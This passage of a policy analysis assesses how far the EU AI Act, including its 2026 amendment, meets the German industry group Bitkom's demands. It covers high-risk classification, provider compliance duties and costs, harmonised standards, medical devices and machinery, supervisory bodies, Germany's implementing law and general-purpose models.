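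Defenders of the exemption can reply that providers would have classified their own systems under the 2021 proposal too, since they decide and describe what a system is for. The exemption's conditions are narrow, it does not cover systems that profile people, and a provider has to put its reasoning in writing. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

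The safeguards are real, but nearly all of them depend on an authority deciding to check the provider's assessment. A rejected applicant or a worker who suspects a wrong classification can find the system in the database, but since the 2026 amendment the entry no longer has to give the provider's reasons. This makes the civil-society objection stronger than it was in 2024. Parliament's notification procedure would have put the assessment before an authority in advance, but with the delay that Bitkom feared.

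### The demands on classification

The 2024 law partly meets Bitkom's demand for a cumulative test. Legislators dropped the rule that made every system with a listed use automatically high-risk and added a second step, as Bitkom wanted. But that step mostly concerns the system's role in a decision, and on the Commission's reading, the law does not require a separate finding of significant risk.

The adopted law also goes a small way towards meeting Bitkom's demand for a definition of "significant risks". Article 3 now defines "risk", which the 2021 proposal did not, and the four conditions give companies more concrete guidance than the word "significant" alone. The law still does not define how serious a risk must be to count as significant.

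The Act also partly meets the demand for assessment by context. Under both the narrower entry on task allocation and the exemption, a system's classification depends on the details of its use, as the call-centre and truck examples show. However, the classification does not take into account how little harm the shop's payment model could do.

Bitkom later asked for the Act to follow the risk classes of each product law, but it does not. The 2026 definition of "safety component" eases this problem for some components, but a medium-risk medical device that is an AI system and needs an outside assessment is still high-risk under the Act.

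## Showing that a high-risk system complies

The provider of a high-risk system has to prove that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it and keep monitoring it afterwards. In August 2021 Bitkom worried more about the number of duties at this stage than about any single one. It also worried that the standards and authorities companies would depend on might not be ready in time.

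### What a provider has to do

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The 2024 Act gives it these tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Build the system to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The company must manage risks, check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system keep logs. A person must be able to oversee the system, and it must be accurate, robust and secure.
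2. Run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and responsibilities within the company.
3. Complete the conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment software do this themselves. Outside bodies are involved for some biometric systems, and for products where the product law requires it.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system in the EU database.
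5. After the sale, collect data on how the system performs, correct faults and report serious incidents.

In 2021 Bitkom objected only in general terms to the "sum and overlap" of these duties. In July 2023 it called the original monitoring and evaluation duties excessive and welcomed the changes that the Council and Parliament had made.

The 2024 Act kept some of the proposed softening of the requirements. The 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", while the Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Providers also need to address only risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But they must still assess foreseeable misuse, a requirement the Council had wanted to drop.

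Bitkom also opposed Parliament's idea that deployers assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, which it saw as double regulation. The legislators kept the assessment but limited it mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

### What compliance costs

The Commission published its own estimates with the 2021 proposal. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, it expected the provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost in total. It estimated that human oversight would cost the user a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

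The supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the cost of the requirements higher, at about €29,000 per system, or 17 per cent, for a company that did none of the required work already. The Commission's figure is lower partly because it left out work that companies would do anyway and counted human oversight separately. The study also estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A company needs only one quality management system, however many products it sells, so a startup with a single product pays far more per product than a company with many.

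In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS objected that the €31 billion came from applying the 17 per cent to AI investment in general, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. They were right about the total. The €400,000 is roughly the study's highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance, so it is realistic for a company that has no quality management system, but too high for one that does.

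All of these numbers are forecasts. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the legislators conceded that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but they blamed the late arrival of standards and authorities rather than the requirements themselves. In Bitkom's evidence to the German parliament, *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, Pawelczyk (2026) cites a Bitkom figure that 93 per cent of companies rate the effort of implementing the Act as fairly or very high. That figure measures opinion, and nobody could have measured the cost of the high-risk duties because they had not yet begun to apply.

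### Harmonised standards and the Commission's substitutes

The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but does not specify what level is appropriate for recruitment software or how to test it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use other methods, but then it has to show for itself that it meets those requirements.

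Because no such standards existed in 2021, Bitkom asked the Commission to order them before the Act was published, and to take part in the drafting so that they would qualify for citation. Article 40 of the 2024 Act requires the Commission to request standards covering all the high-risk requirements "without undue delay", and to ask that they be consistent with the standards for regulated products.

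The legislators changed Article 41, on common specifications, much more. In January 2022 Bitkom proposed wording to limit these substitute rules, which the Commission writes, to exceptional cases.

| Text | When the Commission may write common specifications |
|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | No harmonised standard exists, the Commission considers the existing ones insufficient, or it sees a specific safety or fundamental-rights concern |
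| Bitkom's redraft | A standard fails to meet the requirements, the drafting is unduly late, or the standards bodies refuse the request without reason |
| 2024 Act | The standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that do not match it or neglect fundamental rights; and the Commission has cited no suitable standard and expects to cite none within a reasonable period |

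Bitkom's redraft lists its three conditions without an "or" between them. Read literally, it requires all three to be met at once, which is impossible because standards bodies cannot both refuse to write a standard and write an inadequate one. If Bitkom meant the conditions as alternatives, the 2024 Act comes close to its proposal.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published. They missed the first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). The other standards were still in development. The timeline does not mention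 a citation of the new standard in the Official Journal, and without that citation the standard creates no presumption of conformity.

Bitkom got the early request, but it did not help much. One likely reason is that the drafters had to start from a legal text that kept changing until 2024. Bitkom had also insisted that industry take part in the drafting, and industry experts sit on the responsible committee, so it is difficult to blame the delay on the Commission alone.

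Bitkom's paper recommended adopting ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management, as a harmonised standard. This would not have been enough to show compliance with Article 9 of the Act, because the standard helps organisations manage risks to their own objectives, whereas Article 9 covers risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The delay has also weakened Bitkom's position on common specifications. Under Article 41, a missed deadline for standards is one of the conditions for the Commission to write its own rules, so the Commission now has a stronger legal basis for doing so.

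### More time and lighter duties

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Commission had instead proposed that the duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and other aids were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but the duties could again start before the standards are ready, which is the problem Bitkom raised in 2021.

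A company that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to sell early, and some older high-risk systems may stay on the market for years without a conformity assessment under the Act.

The amendment gives smaller companies further relief:

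- Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps", a class of companies with fewer than 750 employees, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.
- SMEs may simplify parts of their quality management system if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Previously only microenterprises could do so.
- Fines for small mid-caps are now subject to the lower of the Act's two ceilings, a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, as they already were for SMEs.

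The second of these affects costs most, given the study's estimate for quality management. How much it saves depends on guidelines the Commission still has to write.

### Medical devices and machinery

The list of product laws has two sections. For products in section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in section B, such as cars and aircraft, those requirements still apply only through each sector's own rules.

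Bitkom warned in August 2021 that the AI rules would overlap with the Medical Device Regulation and the draft Machinery Regulation, which were either in section A or due to be added to it. In July 2023 Bitkom asked in a footnote for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) to be moved to section B. It argued that manufacturers already had trouble getting innovative devices approved, and that legislators could add AI requirements when they next revised the medical rules.

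The 2024 Act left both medical devices and machinery in section A. During the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, Parliament proposed moving all the product laws to section B, as Cuatrecasas reports, but the final text moved only machinery. The amendment addressed Bitkom's 2021 warning about machinery but not its one specific request, which concerned medical devices.

Manufacturers of medical devices got some help. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because a product law already gives equivalent protection. By 1 August 2027 it must also publish guidance on combining the two sets of rules. The legislators maintain that the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. This describes the requirements fairly, but a manufacturer can still end up with two sets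 of documents about the same device.

Trade unions object to moving the AI requirements for machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation, and they argue that workers' protection is uncertain until then. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

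Machinery's uncertain position is due more to the postponement than to its move out of section A. If it had stayed there, the high-risk rules still would not have applied to it before August 2028. But the move adds a risk, because machinery now depends on the Commission finishing its new rules on time, and the Commission and the standards bodies have already missed several deadlines under the Act.

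### Who supervises and who advises

Bitkom wanted a committee of experts from business, science and research to assist the European AI Board. The 2024 Act divides that role between two bodies. The Board itself has one representative per member state. An advisory forum of industry, startups, civil society and academia advises both the Board and the Commission. A separate scientific panel supports enforcement, particularly for general-purpose models, and its members must be independent of AI providers. Business therefore has a formal voice in the forum, alongside its critics, but no seat on the panel. This separation makes sense because the panel helps to investigate companies.

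Bitkom also doubted that the notified bodies would be able to check AI systems. In 2026 the legislators confirmed that the framework for conformity assessment was late. They introduced a single application for bodies that want approval under both the AI Act and a product law, and they allowed bodies already approved under a product law to assess AI systems under certain conditions. The recitals limit this permission to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out in January 2028, half a year before the requirements for products apply. The article itself only requires these bodies to apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, so it is not clear what happens to a body whose application is still pending.

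The 2021 proposal allowed member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, while the 2024 Act requires every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others. Companies in a sandbox that follow the authority's guidance in good faith do not face fines under the Act, though they remain liable for harm to third parties. The 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for setting up the sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027, and allowed the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox. The law now gives sandboxes something close to the "central role" that Bitkom wanted, except that companies in some countries may have to wait until 2027 to use one.

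### Germany's implementing law

Each member state decides which authorities enforce the Act. The rules on national authorities applied from 2 August 2025, but the Bundestag was not due to vote on the German bill until 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, has since cleared the law.

The bill made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, the main authority and left some sectors to others, such as BaFin for finance. Pawelczyk called this complex but pragmatic. Bitkom's main objection was that each of the 16 states would choose an authority to supervise its public bodies' use of AI, which could produce 16 different interpretations. It asked for a nationwide solution or, failing that, binding coordination.

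Bitkom also wanted one lead authority for any provider that falls under several, and a commitment that Germany would not interpret the Act more strictly than other countries. As in 2021, it cited data protection as a warning. It also repeated two requests from its August 2021 paper, for faster approval of testing bodies and for a council of business experts to advise the authorities. The objection about the 16 states is reasonable, but it concerns only AI that state bodies supply or use, so it would not affect a company that sells recruitment software to private employers.

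In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the Federal Network Agency's central role and called for enough supervisory capacity to be built up quickly.

### General-purpose models

In 2023 Bitkom opposed special duties for foundation models, although its 2021 doubt about product-safety rules for "foundational" systems could have been an argument for separate rules. Product safety starts from an intended purpose, and a model that can write job advertisements, computer code and medical summaries does not have one. Bitkom wanted developers to give documentation and instructions to the companies that build on their models, with strict requirements only where someone used a model for a high-risk purpose. It asked for the deletion of Parliament's proposed duties on risk monitoring, bias, evaluation, energy use and illegal content.

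Bitkom was right that a developer cannot foresee every use of a model. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it or inspect its training data, so only the model's developer can address some of the risks. Bitkom acknowledged that these companies often lack the data and knowledge to meet the requirements.

The chapter adopted in 2024 follows Bitkom's approach for most models and departs from it for the largest. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and inform the companies that build on them. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, which Bitkom had called unfeasible. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models and reduce their risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As of October 2026, the Commission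 had not requested any harmonised standards for these models, and the European Parliament notes that the code of practice recommended instead creates no presumption of conformity.

### Reactions to the adopted texts

Bitkom criticised the final text in early 2024, on the day the member states' ambassadors voted on it. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's executive board said in a statement that Euro Security reprinted that the Act would "hardly provide more legal certainty". She complained that it duplicated or even contradicted the rules for medical devices and machinery. Bitkom also criticised the requirements for general-purpose models as rigid and unnecessary.

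The first complaint was harsh, since the legislators had narrowed the definition of AI and exempted some systems from the high-risk class, as Bitkom had asked. It looked fairer later, because the Commission issued its guidance on high-risk systems late and the legislators reopened the Act within two years, partly to clarify it.

The 2026 amendment drew criticism from opposite directions. Raposo (2026) argues in a legal commentary, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has mainly given itself more time. The changes are largely cosmetic for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, whose requirements barely changed, but less so for machinery or small companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation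 drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. That drive also covers data protection law, so neither complaint is only about AI.

### The demands on compliance

The Commission met Bitkom's demand for early standardisation requests by sending its request more than a year before the Act was published. It did not meet the related demand that standards be developed and listed quickly. Bitkom's demand for limits on common specifications was met, at least in the form Bitkom proposed in January 2022.

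The law now partly meets Bitkom's demand for a clear fit with product law. Machinery has moved to section B, and manufacturers of other products can expect some relief, though much of it depends on measures the Commission has yet to adopt. Medical devices are still in section A.

The law provides the expert advice to the AI Board that Bitkom asked for, although through two bodies instead of one. It also gives sandboxes the role Bitkom wanted, but with a delay. By the legislators' own account of the delays, the bodies that check and supervise AI do not yet have the capacity Bitkom called for, though the 2026 amendment makes it easier for testing bodies to qualify.

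Bitkom's 2023 request to spare foundation models from special duties is partly met, because the heaviest duties apply only to the largest models.
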